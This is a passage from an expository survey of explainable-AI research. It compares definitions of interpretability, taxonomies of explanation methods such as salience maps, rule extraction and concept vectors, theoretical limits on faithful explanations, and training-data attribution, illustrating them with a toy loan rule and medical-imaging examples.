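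Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, review 58 papers, most of them surveys, and list 23 that call for more formalism in the field, including agreed definitions. They quote three ways of distinguishing interpretability from explainability. In one, interpretability is a property of an explanation; in another, it is an ability to explain; and in the third, interpretation means translating abstract concepts into insights useful for domain knowledge. In Saeed and Omlin's own definition, explainability provides insights to a target audience to meet a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows about the domain.

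*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveys 100 user studies in which people tried out or assessed systems such as search engines and recommenders. It counts the keywords in the studies' definitions of "explanation", "explainability" and "XAI". "Understand", "user", "system", "model" and "decision" were common in definitions of all three terms. Definitions of "explanation" focused more on content, with words like "reason" and "justification", while those of "XAI" more often mentioned transparency and trust. The word "AI" appeared 45 times in definitions of "XAI", five times in those of "explainability" and not at all among the keywords for "explanation".

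Two authors can both write "understand" and mean different things by it, so shared keywords do not necessarily indicate agreement. More interestingly, none of the main keywords listed for "explanation" or "explainability" concerns whether an explanation is true.

Palacio and colleagues argue that loose terms cause practical problems, and cite the study of adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. Researchers proposed many defences before they had agreed on what counted as an attack or what an attacker could see and do. Others quickly showed that many of the defences didn't work. Explanation methods may have a similar problem if each developer can choose a definition that their method already meets.

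### Four test cases

The definitions are easier to judge on cases where the right verdict is fairly clear. Suppose a company publishes every parameter of a network the size of ResNet. Engineers can inspect and run it, but it is too complex to follow. Most of the definitions correctly exclude this network. Rudin's does, because complexity alone can make a model a black box. Gilpin and colleagues wouldn't call it interpretable either, although they would count the published parameters as a complete explanation, which is a strange use of "explanation". Palacio and colleagues first define an explanation as "the process of describing one or more facts", which would include printing out the parameters, but they avoid this problem by also requiring that the description help a person understand. It is unclear whether the network meets the definition from Graziani and colleagues, which depends on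 whether a translation is possible, because someone might find one later. Anyone who uses "transparent" to mean "open to inspection" has to call the network transparent.

People can sometimes understand each decision a model makes without understanding the model as a whole. A decision tree, for example, is a flow chart of questions about the features, and each of its end points, or leaves, gives an output. Nobody could take in a whole tree with ten thousand leaves. But if the tree is balanced and asks only yes-or-no questions, each decision takes at most 14 questions, so a person could follow the path to her own result in a few minutes.

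A definition that gives a model a single rating can't express that a person may understand one of its decisions but not all of them. Some researchers call whole classes of models interpretable, including decision trees, and so misjudge the tree as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim criticise this practice, but their own definition doesn't specify whether the person has to understand one decision or all of them. Counting leaves leads to the opposite mistake, because it ignores how short the paths are. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, reports that most algorithms measure comprehensibility by complexity in this way, despite evidence that the two don't correspond. Rudin suggests keeping models sparse because people can handle only about seven items at once. This would exclude the tree and, if the number is taken strictly, a path of 14 questions as well.

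Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. A patient reader would make few mistakes with the tree, so it would score well even if she had no idea what sort of applicant it favours. In their experiment, 390 people gave about 3,000 judgements of how plausible they found individual learned rules, and showed no strong preference for shorter ones. But such judgements have little bearing on a tree of this size. Zhong's definition works best here because it makes a model's interpretability depend on how well an observer can understand the mechanisms relevant to a question. An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" only needs to understand a single path through the tree.

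The loan rule provides an example of a short linear model with meaningless feature names. The lender can replace the rule with a sum and approve an application if J + D + 2G is at least 2, which gives the same decision in all eight cases. Suppose the applicant sees it only in this form:

approve if x17 + x42 + 2·x88 is at least 2

Her values are 1, 0 and 0, so her total is 1. She can confirm the refusal and predict every other case correctly, but she can't tell that a guarantor would get her the loan. Fürnkranz and colleagues' test of comprehensibility therefore gives the wrong result for this model, as does any measure based only on size. Rudin's definition arguably counts it as interpretable too, because sparsity and additivity are among the constraints she lists, though the model is hardly useful to the applicant. Gilpin and colleagues exclude it by requiring a vocabulary that is meaningful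 to the user, and Doshi-Velez and Kim by requiring "understandable terms". Zhong distinguishes the interpretability of the data from that of the model, and so can locate the fault in the data. If the lender told the applicant what the three names stand for, she would understand the model at once, although its parameters would be the same. This strongly suggests that interpretability is not a property of the model alone.

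The remaining case is a convincing but false rationale, such as the lender's statement that it never lends to people with high debt. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition fails to exclude this, since the lender has presented something in understandable terms and the definition doesn't require it to be true. Saeed and Omlin's has the same fault, because the statement makes sense given what the applicant knows about lending. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues come close to excluding it by associating explainability with an interface that is both comprehensible and "an accurate proxy of the decision maker", but their final definition drops the requirement of accuracy.

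Palacio and colleagues exclude the false statement because it doesn't describe a fact. But they count an interpretation as valid if its statements cohere, so a coherent misreading of a true explanation would pass. Graziani and colleagues also exclude the false statement, because they require a translation to preserve validity, though they sometimes allow approximations. Gilpin and colleagues would deny that the statement makes the model explainable, because predictions based on it are wrong. They also consider it unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand. Zhong's definition allows an account to include reasons and causes only "when those claims are warranted", but it leaves faithfulness to separate tests.

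Doshi-Velez and Kim's experiments would be better than their definition at catching this falsehood. If someone asked the applicant to predict the decision for a person with high debt and a guarantor, she would get it wrong. Rudin describes a case that would be harder to catch. A model uses people's age and criminal history to predict whether they will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in her datasets, so the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the model's predictions fairly accurately. Someone who believed the rule would do well in an experiment that asked for predictions. But for Rudin, the rule doesn't explain what the model is doing, because the model doesn't use race as an input.

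## The taxonomy of Gilpin and colleagues

Rudin's example shows that people can predict many of a model's outputs from a false account of it, so anyone assessing an explanation has to decide what it should be accurate about. Gilpin and colleagues, a group at MIT, point out that two methods with the same stated purpose may answer very different questions. *Explaining Explanations* proposes two measures for judging explanations and sorts methods by what they explain about a deep neural network, meaning a network with many layers.

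### Two measures and a curve

The two measures are interpretability and completeness. An explanation's interpretability depends on its simplicity and on people's knowledge and biases. An explanation is more complete if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" differently, to mean a gap in the problem that engineers have set for a model. For example, a lender may care about discrimination but train its model only to predict repayment. The problem would still leave out discrimination even if the explanation of the model were perfectly complete.

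Gilpin and colleagues think that it is difficult to achieve interpretability and completeness at the same time. They want methods to offer descriptions at several levels of detail, and they want researchers to judge a method by the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness. For a surrogate model, one can measure simplicity by counting the features it uses. The same count gives a small curve for the loan rule:

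| Features mentioned | One of the best explanations | Errors in eight cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Approve everyone | 3 |
| 1 | Approve people with a guarantor | 1 |
| 2 | Approve people with low debt or a guarantor | 1 |
| 3 | Approve people with a steady job and low debt, or a guarantor | 0 |

An evaluator who looked only at one-feature explanations could not tell a method limited to them from one that can also give the full rule. But a curve of average accuracy doesn't show that the two-feature explanation is a better guide for the refused applicant than the one-feature explanation, since each makes one error.

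### The danger of persuasion

The curve is partly a safeguard against explanations that persuade people without informing them. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. If researchers test explanations on people and then imitate whatever scores best, they may gradually select for persuasion. Herman suggests describing the model first and adapting the explanation to the user separately. A researcher could fit an accurate decision tree, perhaps 40 levels deep, and then cut it to 10 levels for human readers. Comparing the two trees would show how much the cut reduced accuracy.

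Gilpin and colleagues add that a simplification is especially unethical if someone has optimised it to hide a system's undesirable attributes. They also credit Herman with the claim that human evaluations imply "a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions". Herman is more tentative and has a somewhat different worry, that tests may reward explanations for agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, even if this makes the explanations more complex. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) repeats the claim of a bias towards simplicity as a fact about humans.

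The evidence for such a bias is weak. In two of the four domains that Fürnkranz and colleagues tested, people preferred longer rules. Persuasion is still a danger, but a long explanation can probably mislead people as easily as a short one. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants found 60% of the explanations for a model's incorrect predictions convincing. Some of those explanations may have been faithful to the model, but anyone they convinced would probably miss the error.

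### Explanations of processing

Explanations of a network's processing answer the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?" Gilpin and colleagues compare them to a program's execution trace, a record of the steps a program takes on one run. A full trace of ResNet classifying one picture would be far too long to follow, so an explanation has to simplify it. It can use a surrogate, a simpler model that behaves like the network, or a salience map, which highlights the parts of the input or computation that matter most.

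Some surrogates are linear models, such as those LIME fits to a network's behaviour near one input. Others are decision trees. DeepRED removes unnecessary inputs and then uses C4.5, a standard algorithm for learning compact trees. DeepRED's trees can imitate a network closely, but they can be very large, and building them takes a lot of time and memory. ANN-DT creates extra training examples by sampling and fits a tree to them.

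Rule extraction turns a network into if-then rules. For example, a single unit can implement the loan rule by adding J + D + 2G and approving the application if the total is at least 2. A "decompositional" method examines the unit's parameters to find sets of inputs that reach the threshold whatever the other inputs are. A guarantor alone is enough, and so is a steady job combined with low debt. The method therefore returns two rules, "if G, approve" and "if J and D, approve", which together are the loan rule.

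The KT method works in roughly this way on every unit, layer by layer, then combines the results into rules about the network's original inputs. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs: 3 inputs have 8 subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. Hiroshi Tsukimoto's similar method takes polynomial time, which grows much more slowly.

"Pedagogical" methods ignore the parameters and look for patterns linking inputs to outputs. Eight queries would be enough to recover the loan rule. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to try them all, so these methods must use samples or test ranges of inputs, and they may miss rare behaviour. Gilpin and colleagues caution that extracted rules may not be truly faithful to the network.

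The simplest way to make a salience map is occlusion. In Matthew Zeiler's procedure, a program covers one part of a picture at a time, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Karen Simonyan's gradient method is faster but requires access to the network's parameters. For each pixel, it calculates the derivative

∂h(x) / ∂x(a,b)

where h(x) is the network's score for a class, such as "wolf", and x(a,b) is the pixel at position (a,b). The derivative measures how fast the score would change if the pixel changed slightly.

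These two methods can give different results for the same decision, both of them correct. Suppose the lender's model computes a score of (J + D + 2G)/2, caps it at 1 and approves anyone who scores 1. The refused applicant (J=1, D=0, G=0) scores 0.5. Occlusion, with 0 as the replacement value, highlights only her steady job, the one feature that counted in her favour, because removing it lowers her score to 0 and her other two features are already 0. The gradient is 0.5 for job, 0.5 for debt and 1 for guarantor, so the gradient map gives her job as much weight as her debt, although she already has a job and can't gain anything more from it.

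Another problem arises with an applicant who has all three advantages. Without the cap she would score 2, so small changes to her features leave her score at 1 and the gradient is zero for all of them. This is the saturation problem, which *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) identifies as a weakness of the original gradient method. Occlusion fails here too, because she would still get the loan after losing any one advantage. Later methods, such as Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, send quantities other than plain gradients through the network. According to Gilpin and colleagues, each method balances showing where the network's units respond most strongly with showing where changes would most affect the output.

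### Explanations of representation

Explanations of representation answer the question "What information does the network contain?" Gilpin and colleagues compare them to explanations of a program's internal data structures. If a network for judging loans had a unit that responded only to applicants with both a steady job and low debt, a researcher could report this without explaining any particular decision. Representations are easier to survey than operations. ResNet performs billions of operations, but they are organised into about 100 layers, each computing 64 to 2,048 channels of information per pixel.

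Researchers can study a whole layer by using its output for a new task. Razavian and colleagues took an internal layer of a network trained to classify everyday objects and fed its output to a simple classifier. The classifier could tell bird species apart, among other tasks, and it beat the best existing systems. The layer must therefore have contained information useful for much more than the original task.

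To study a single unit, researchers can find the pictures that make it respond most strongly or use an algorithm to create such a picture. A more quantitative method, network dissection, measures how well each unit locates labelled objects, parts, textures and colours in pictures.

A concept may also correspond to a combination of units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) represents such a combination with a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "striped", a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, records how the units in one layer respond to each, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of responses. The vector points at right angles to the classifier's boundary, towards the striped side. The researcher then calculates whether moving a zebra picture's responses slightly in that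 direction would raise the network's "zebra" score. The final result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which it would.

Even a random collection of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random pictures for comparison. They reject a concept if its results don't differ significantly from one half.

Gilpin and colleagues found relatively little work on representation, and suspected this was because such work is difficult to evaluate. Researchers have since greatly extended this work, particularly by studying mechanisms inside networks.

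### Explanation-producing systems

Engineers can also design a network to make its workings easier to explain. Gilpin and colleagues call such networks explanation-producing and describe three main kinds.

An attention network learns weights that control how much information from each part of the input reaches later parts of the network. Engineers usually add attention to improve performance, but the weights also show where information flows. Andrew Ross and colleagues went further and adjusted a network's sensitivity to its inputs during training, to make the network "right for the right reasons".

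In a disentangled representation, each dimension describes a separate, meaningful factor. For pictures of faces, one dimension might represent the direction of the head and another the lighting. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, so methods such as Beta-VAE change the training objective to encourage it.

Other systems learn from large collections of human-written explanations to generate explanations as text. They answer a question about a picture and add a sentence with "because" to explain the answer. In one system that Gilpin and colleagues describe, the network first reaches its decision and then generates an explanation based on it. The text can therefore be fluent and sensible without reflecting how the network decided. This problem became more important with later systems that explain themselves.

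### Four kinds of evaluation

Gilpin and colleagues argue that these classes need different tests:

| Class | Methods | Suggested evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Processing | Surrogates, decision trees, rule extraction, salience maps | Completeness compared with the original model; completeness on a substitute task |
| Representation | Roles of layers, units and vectors | Completeness on a substitute task; ability to detect biased models |
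| Explanation-producing | Attention, disentangled representations, generated text | Human evaluation; ability to detect biased models |

An evaluator can compare a surrogate's outputs directly with the network's, ideally near the input in question. A salience map doesn't predict outputs, so it must be evaluated with a substitute task. Marco Ancona and colleagues covered each part of a picture in turn and checked whether the map highlighted the parts that made the most difference to the network's output. This test treats occlusion as the truth, although occlusion is itself a salience method with faults. For the refused applicant, the gradient map would do badly on the test because it differs from an occlusion map that highlights only her job.

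Human evaluation mostly checks whether explanations match people's expectations. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) treats this persuasiveness as a property in its own right, which researchers can measure by comparing explanations with the parts of the input that people marked as important. The comparison works for uncontroversial tasks such as recognising objects, but less well for complicated ones, where different groups may mark different things. Gilpin and colleagues note that when a system produces its own explanations, a strange one may come from bad decision-making or from a bad explanation generator, and a reasonable one may conceal unreasonable decision-making.

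Detecting biased models is a more demanding test because researchers can create the bias themselves. Kim and colleagues used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. In one version the caption was always correct, so a network could learn to read it and ignore the rest of the picture. In others, a random word such as "rabbit" sometimes replaced the correct one. They trained four networks with different proportions of random captions and tested each on pictures without captions. A network whose accuracy stayed high must have been relying on the picture.

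The concept vectors closely matched these results. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the picture vector scored high. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. As captions became less reliable, accuracy on uncaptioned pictures and the picture vector's score both increased.

Kim and colleagues also showed salience maps of the same kind of pictures to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the correct order of importance only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

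This is good evidence that salience maps can mislead people, but it is not a fair comparison of the two methods. The researchers calculated the concept scores and did not ask people to interpret them. They also knew to look for captions because they had added them. An engineer who didn't suspect that captions mattered would have no reason to create a caption vector.

### Problems with the scheme

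Gilpin and colleagues use "interpretable" in two ways. Their introduction applies it to models, as when they write that explainable models are "interpretable by default", but their definitions make interpretability a measure of explanations. Later surveys differ in which use they adopt. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) presents Gilpin and colleagues' view as a distinction between interpretable and explainable models, and *Explain To Decide* (2023) presents it as a way to evaluate explanations.

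The two uses are compatible if an interpretable model is one that comes with an understandable description. Gilpin and colleagues almost give this definition when they say that an interpretable system must produce descriptions simple enough for a person to understand. But "it sorts pictures into categories" is an understandable description of ResNet, so the definition needs a minimum level of completeness, which they don't specify. Reporting where a particular explanation lies on the curve would be safer than calling the model interpretable.

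Their account of processing has a more serious problem, because they describe these explanations as "admittedly non-representative of the underlying decision processes" and then recommend judging them by their faithfulness to the model. The best reply is that an explanation can be faithful to a model's outputs without representing its steps. For example, the two loan programs that reach the same decisions by different steps could serve as surrogates for each other.

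This reply makes the evaluation consistent but undermines the comparison with an execution trace, which records actual steps. It also doesn't fit the whole class, because decompositional rule extraction examines individual units and a gradient comes from the network's own calculations, so both are about more than the network's outputs. Gilpin and colleagues' description is accurate for surrogates that imitate a network from outside, and they should have limited it to those.

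Gilpin and colleagues' summary of methods oddly lists "human evaluation" as a kind of explanation-producing system, though it is a way of assessing explanations. This is probably a slip, since the same phrase appears in their list of suggested tests for that class, and the summary omits generated text, which they discuss at length. They may instead have meant systems trained on explanations or attention data collected from people. Neither reading affects the rest of the taxonomy.

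Disentangled representations are harder to classify. Gilpin and colleagues put them under explanation-producing systems, but they also help show what information a network contains, as work in the representation class does. One can argue that they belong under explanation-producing systems because engineers design these networks to learn disentangled representations, whereas the representation class covers the study of networks built for other purposes. Gilpin and colleagues support this argument by saying that explanation-producing architectures can simplify processing, representations or other aspects of a system.

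But the defence implies that the taxonomy combines two questions, one about what an explanation covers and one about how engineers built the network. Attention would then make processing easier to explain by design, and disentanglement would do the same for representation. This matters for evaluation because Gilpin and colleagues suggest testing disentangled representations on artificial data with known factors, to see whether the network recovers them. This test is much closer to a substitute task than to the human evaluation and bias detection they recommend for explanation-producing systems in general.

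### How far the trade-off holds

Gilpin and colleagues don't prove that completeness conflicts with interpretability. The two don't always conflict, since one line explains the loan rule completely. Two theoretical papers help establish when the conflict is unavoidable.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the curve an exact definition. An explanation of a model f is a function g that approximates it. The complexity of g, written K(g), is its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. For each limit k, the curve gives the lowest error that an explanation can achieve:

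ε(k) = the minimum error of g as an approximation of f, among all g with K(g) ≤ k

(Strictly, this is a greatest lower bound, because there may be no single best explanation.) The error never increases as k grows. Rao's "complexity gap" theorem states that any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This is nearly true by definition, because a shorter program that always agreed with f would itself be a program for f.

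The definition is still useful because it depends on the complexity of the function, not the size of the network. Someone could train a network with 50 million parameters to reproduce the loan table, and one line would still explain its behaviour completely. But Rao's definition covers only surrogates. A salience map doesn't turn an applicant's features into a decision, so it can't be plotted on this curve.

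Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, connect the length of an explanation with how difficult the AI's task is and how well the AI performs it. Their main theorem is

E[−log Q(Y|X)] + E[L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

where E means the average over the inputs X and correct or desired outputs Y that occur in the AI's environment. The terms have the following meanings:

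- Q(Y|X) is the probability that the AI gives to the output Y for the input X. Its negative logarithm is the log-perplexity, which is low if the AI gives the right outputs high probability.
- e is a completely faithful explanation of the AI's behaviour on X. A program chosen in advance must be able to calculate the probability of every possible output from it, as precisely as anyone wants. This excludes arbitrary labels, such as a serial number for each AI.
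- |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, and L is the maximum number of bits per character, so L|e| is roughly its length in bits. For plain English text, L can be 7.
- C(Y|X) is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces Y when given X.
- The logarithmic term is small compared with a long explanation, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI, the input or the output.

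The proof uses data compression. Someone who knows the AI's probabilities can give likely outputs short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and needs about −log Q(Y|X) bits to encode Y. The explanation supplies these probabilities, so the explanation and the code together form a program that produces Y from X. No such program can be shorter than C(Y|X). The extra terms cover details such as marking where the explanation ends.

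The theorem requires a long explanation when the AI has learned a lot of information, but not when the data are merely unpredictable. Suppose an AI has to predict a million fair coin tosses. A typical sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, but even the best possible AI has a log-perplexity of a million bits, so the explanation can be as short as "each toss is equally likely to be heads or tails". Now suppose the AI always has to reproduce one particular patternless sequence of a million tosses, and does so perfectly. Its log-perplexity is zero, so a completely faithful explanation needs about a million bits, or 143,000 characters.

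The theorem is about length because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical definition of interpretability. Suzuki and Wang assume only that an extremely long explanation can't be interpretable. They don't need to assume that every short one is, since ruling out short explanations is enough to rule out interpretable ones. They calculate that a person reading nonstop for a year could get through about 4 billion bits of English. The parameters of a 7-billion-parameter language model take up 28 billion bits even when heavily compressed, so reading them would take about seven years. A long but repetitive explanation, such as "01" written a million times, may be easy to understand, but it has a short equivalent, and the theorem applies to that instead.

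Suzuki and Wang conclude that, in most applications, people should give up on completely faithful explanations. For explanations of single outputs, this is stronger than the theorem justifies. A program can always produce Y by simply printing it, so C(Y|X) can't be much greater than the length of Y. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of the AI's behaviour on one input to be much longer than the output. A page of text may need a page of explanation, which people can read, and a yes-or-no decision on a loan needs almost none. (A short explanation might still be impossible for other reasons, or too cryptic to be useful.)

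The restriction is more serious for a global explanation. One can treat a million questions as a single input and their answers as a single output. With a few extra instructions, a complete explanation of the model also explains its behaviour on the whole batch. If the answers have no simple common pattern and the model gets most of them right, the explanation has to be very long. This applies even to yes-or-no answers, but not to a million decisions under the loan rule, because they all follow from one line.

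Nobody can calculate how long the explanation would have to be for a real task, because there is no general procedure for computing Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are complex enough for the theorem to matter. Their evidence is that no AI generated text well enough until large language models arrived. This is suggestive, but people may not have found a shorter program that does as well.

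The theorem allows a short and completely faithful explanation if the task is simple or if people accept worse performance, for example by using a surrogate in place of the original model. It also doesn't cover slightly unfaithful explanations, such as a short one that is right about 99% of a model's behaviour. Suzuki and Wang leave the limits on such explanations to future work. They have therefore established Gilpin and colleagues' trade-off only for perfectly complete explanations of models that perform complex tasks well.

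Gilpin and colleagues also suggest aiming for a complete explanation of one important characteristic of a model instead of all its behaviour. In the caption experiment, an engineer could learn whether a network relied on captions without knowing how it would classify every picture. The answer was short, and the engineer could check it by removing the captions.

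## Explaining a model and explaining its outputs

An engineer who finds that a network relies on captions has learned something about its behaviour in general. She may still not know how it detects captions, why it misclassified one particular picture, or what makes a vehicle a cab. Researchers describe work on all of these as explaining AI, but each has a different explanandum. The loan case has five:

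- The input-output function, meaning which applicants the lender approves. The table of eight cases gives all of it.
- The mechanism that computes the function, such as a program that checks for a guarantor first.
- The training that produced the model, including the records of past loans.
- One output, such as the applicant's refusal.
- The fact in the world that the output concerns, which is whether she would have repaid.

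Someone who knows the mechanism can work out the function, and anyone with the function and the applicant's details can work out her result. These inferences don't work in reverse, because many functions can give the same result for one applicant, and programs with different steps can compute the same function. Neither the function nor the mechanism shows which past loans the model was trained on or whether the applicant would have repaid.

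### Attribution to training data

Some researchers explain an output by finding the training examples responsible for it. Suppose the lender's program looks up past borrowers with the same three features as the applicant and approves her if at least half of them repaid. It finds three such borrowers, two of whom defaulted, and refuses her. If the lender deleted either defaulter's record, the program would approve her. But if there had been ten such borrowers and all had defaulted, deleting any one record would change nothing, although together the ten records account for the refusal. Data Shapley, one of the methods that *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reviews, deals with this by using an idea from game theory to average a record's effect over many smaller training sets, in some of which the record makes a difference.

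Retraining a large network once for every example would be far too expensive. Influence functions, which *Under the Influence* (2026) evaluates, estimate how the model's predictions would change if engineers retrained it without a given example. In the standard version, the estimated change in the model's loss (a measure of its error) on a test case t, after leaving out one training example z out of n, is

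(1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(t) are how fast the loss on z and on t changes with each parameter. H describes the curvature of the average training loss, which determines how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The result is large if leaving out z would shift the parameters in a direction that strongly affects the loss on t.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the parameters would move only slightly. Neither assumption is reliable for large networks, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cites several studies that found influence functions fragile and inaccurate on them. A high score can also be misleading. *Under the Influence* points out that earlier evaluations on language models did not check whether high-scoring examples had the property that mattered. A researcher looking for the documents from which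 a model learned French law might find documents that are merely written in French.

To find which training data influenced a text that a model has generated, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model slightly towards and away from that text and measure how the loss on each training sample changes. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they still call finding the most influential training data "a fundamental open problem".

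### Why the model predicts pneumonia and why the patient has it

Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that used the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. The word is presumably a useful clue because hospitals use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move. If such a network predicts that a patient has pneumonia, the correct explanation of the prediction might be that a portable machine took the picture, whereas the explanation of her pneumonia is that an infection inflamed her lungs.

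A common problem in medical imaging is that a model can use confounders, which here are facts that correlate with a condition in the data but aren't signs of it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) report this for hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, and *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* describes similar findings for COVID-19.

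Confusing the two questions can be dangerous. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, discusses a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. "Asthma lowered this patient's estimated risk" would be a faithful explanation of such an estimate. But the patients with asthma died less often because they received more aggressive treatment, not because asthma protected them. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would lose the care that had made the prediction accurate.

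Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap by themselves. They distinguish the phenomenon f, the model h that approximates it, and the explanation g that approximates h. Reliability tests compare h's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness tests compare g with h. Neither test compares the workings of h with the causes of f. If a hospital used its portable machine for every pneumonia patient and nobody else, a model that looked for the word "portable" would always be right there, and "it looks for the word" would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody would learn anything about pneumonia from it.

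This model would fail if someone X-rayed a healthy person with the portable machine. A model that also predicted the results of many such interventions would be much better evidence about causes. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they say the missing evidence must come from outside, for example from interventions on the phenomenon. They also say scientists can use explanations of models as hypotheses to test. *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups* similarly warns that its feature scores describe the model and don't establish that any feature causes sepsis.

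Even a feature score can describe either the model or the data. Suppose most applicants with steady jobs own cars, and the loan rule ignores cars. A score that is "true to the model" gives car ownership zero, while one that is "true to the data" may give it some credit, because owning a car is evidence of having a steady job. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. The refused applicant needs a score that is true to the model, since buying a car won't get her the loan. A biologist may prefer one that is true to the data, because a model can rely on one gene and ignore others that carry the same information.

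### Lipton's scheme

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else the model can tell people. He describes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and go through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
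- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training algorithm, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a unique solution.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. The formula x17 + x42 + 2·x88 is easy to simulate but isn't decomposable, because its inputs have meaningless names. A linear model with a million clearly named features is decomposable but too large to simulate. Algorithmic transparency depends on how the model is trained. There are only 256 possible rules for turning three yes-or-no features into a yes-or-no decision, so a program that tried them all would be certain to find one with the fewest errors on past loans. Engineers have no such guarantee when they train a deep network.

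Lipton uses these distinctions to challenge the common view that linear models are interpretable and deep networks aren't. A linear model with many features may be harder to simulate than a compact neural network. Linear models often need heavily processed features to perform as well as deep networks, and then they lose decomposability. Even clearly named parameters can be misleading. The association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age.

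Post hoc explanations include text, visualisations, local explanations such as salience maps, and examples of similar cases. They can be useful without showing how the model works. Lipton notes that human explanations are of this sort, since people may decide by one process and explain by another. He adds that the division isn't absolute, because some post hoc methods are used to investigate what particular parameters do.

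### Guidotti's four problems

In 2018, Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published another influential scheme, which classifies methods by the problem they solve. Let b be a black box, x one input, X a set of inputs, and D a dataset of inputs with their outputs.

- Model explanation: given b and D, find an interpretable predictor that imitates b over all inputs, and derive an explanation from it.
- Outcome explanation: given b and x, find an interpretable predictor that imitates b near x, and derive an explanation of b(x) from it.
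- Model inspection: given b and X, produce a picture or text that represents some property of b.
- Transparent design: given D but no black box, train a predictor that is itself interpretable, either as a whole or for single inputs.

Suppose the lender keeps its rule secret but lets an auditor submit test applications. The auditor could solve the model explanation problem by trying all eight cases and writing down "(J and D) or G". For the refused applicant, the rule "approve if D or G" would be enough, because it works for everyone with a steady job. For model inspection, the auditor could plot approval rates, which are 100% with a guarantor and 25% without one. In transparent design, the lender would instead learn a readable rule from its loan records and publish it.

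These schemes overlap with the classes that Gilpin and colleagues use, but they don't line up:

| Explanation | Lipton | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree that imitates a whole network | Post hoc | Model explanation | Processing |
| Salience map for one picture | Post hoc | Outcome explanation | Processing |
| Description of what one unit responds to | Post hoc, but helps with decomposability | Model inspection | Representation |
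| Readable rule learned from loan records | Transparency | Transparent design | No class |
| Text from a system trained to explain its answers | Post hoc | Outcome explanation, loosely | Explanation-producing |

Gilpin and colleagues define explanations of processing by a question about one "particular input", but they include decision trees that imitate a network on every input. Guidotti and colleagues separate explanations of single outputs from explanations of the whole model. Lipton calls generated text explanations post hoc because a separate model may produce them without describing how the decision was made, whereas Gilpin and colleagues group them with systems designed to explain themselves. None of these schemes has an obvious place for attribution to training data. The closest category is Lipton's explanation by example, but it reports cases that the model treats as similar, and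 those cases needn't have influenced its training.

Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, build on Lipton's scheme and divide post hoc methods into those that show what a model has learned and those that show why it behaved in a certain way. Their list of post hoc methods includes a network that compares parts of a picture, such as a bird's head, with typical parts from its training pictures and adds up the similarities. Yet they describe its classification process as "interpretable by design". Rudin, who helped develop the network, insists that its explanations are not post hoc, because the comparisons are the calculations that determine the answer.

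### Scope and design are separate questions

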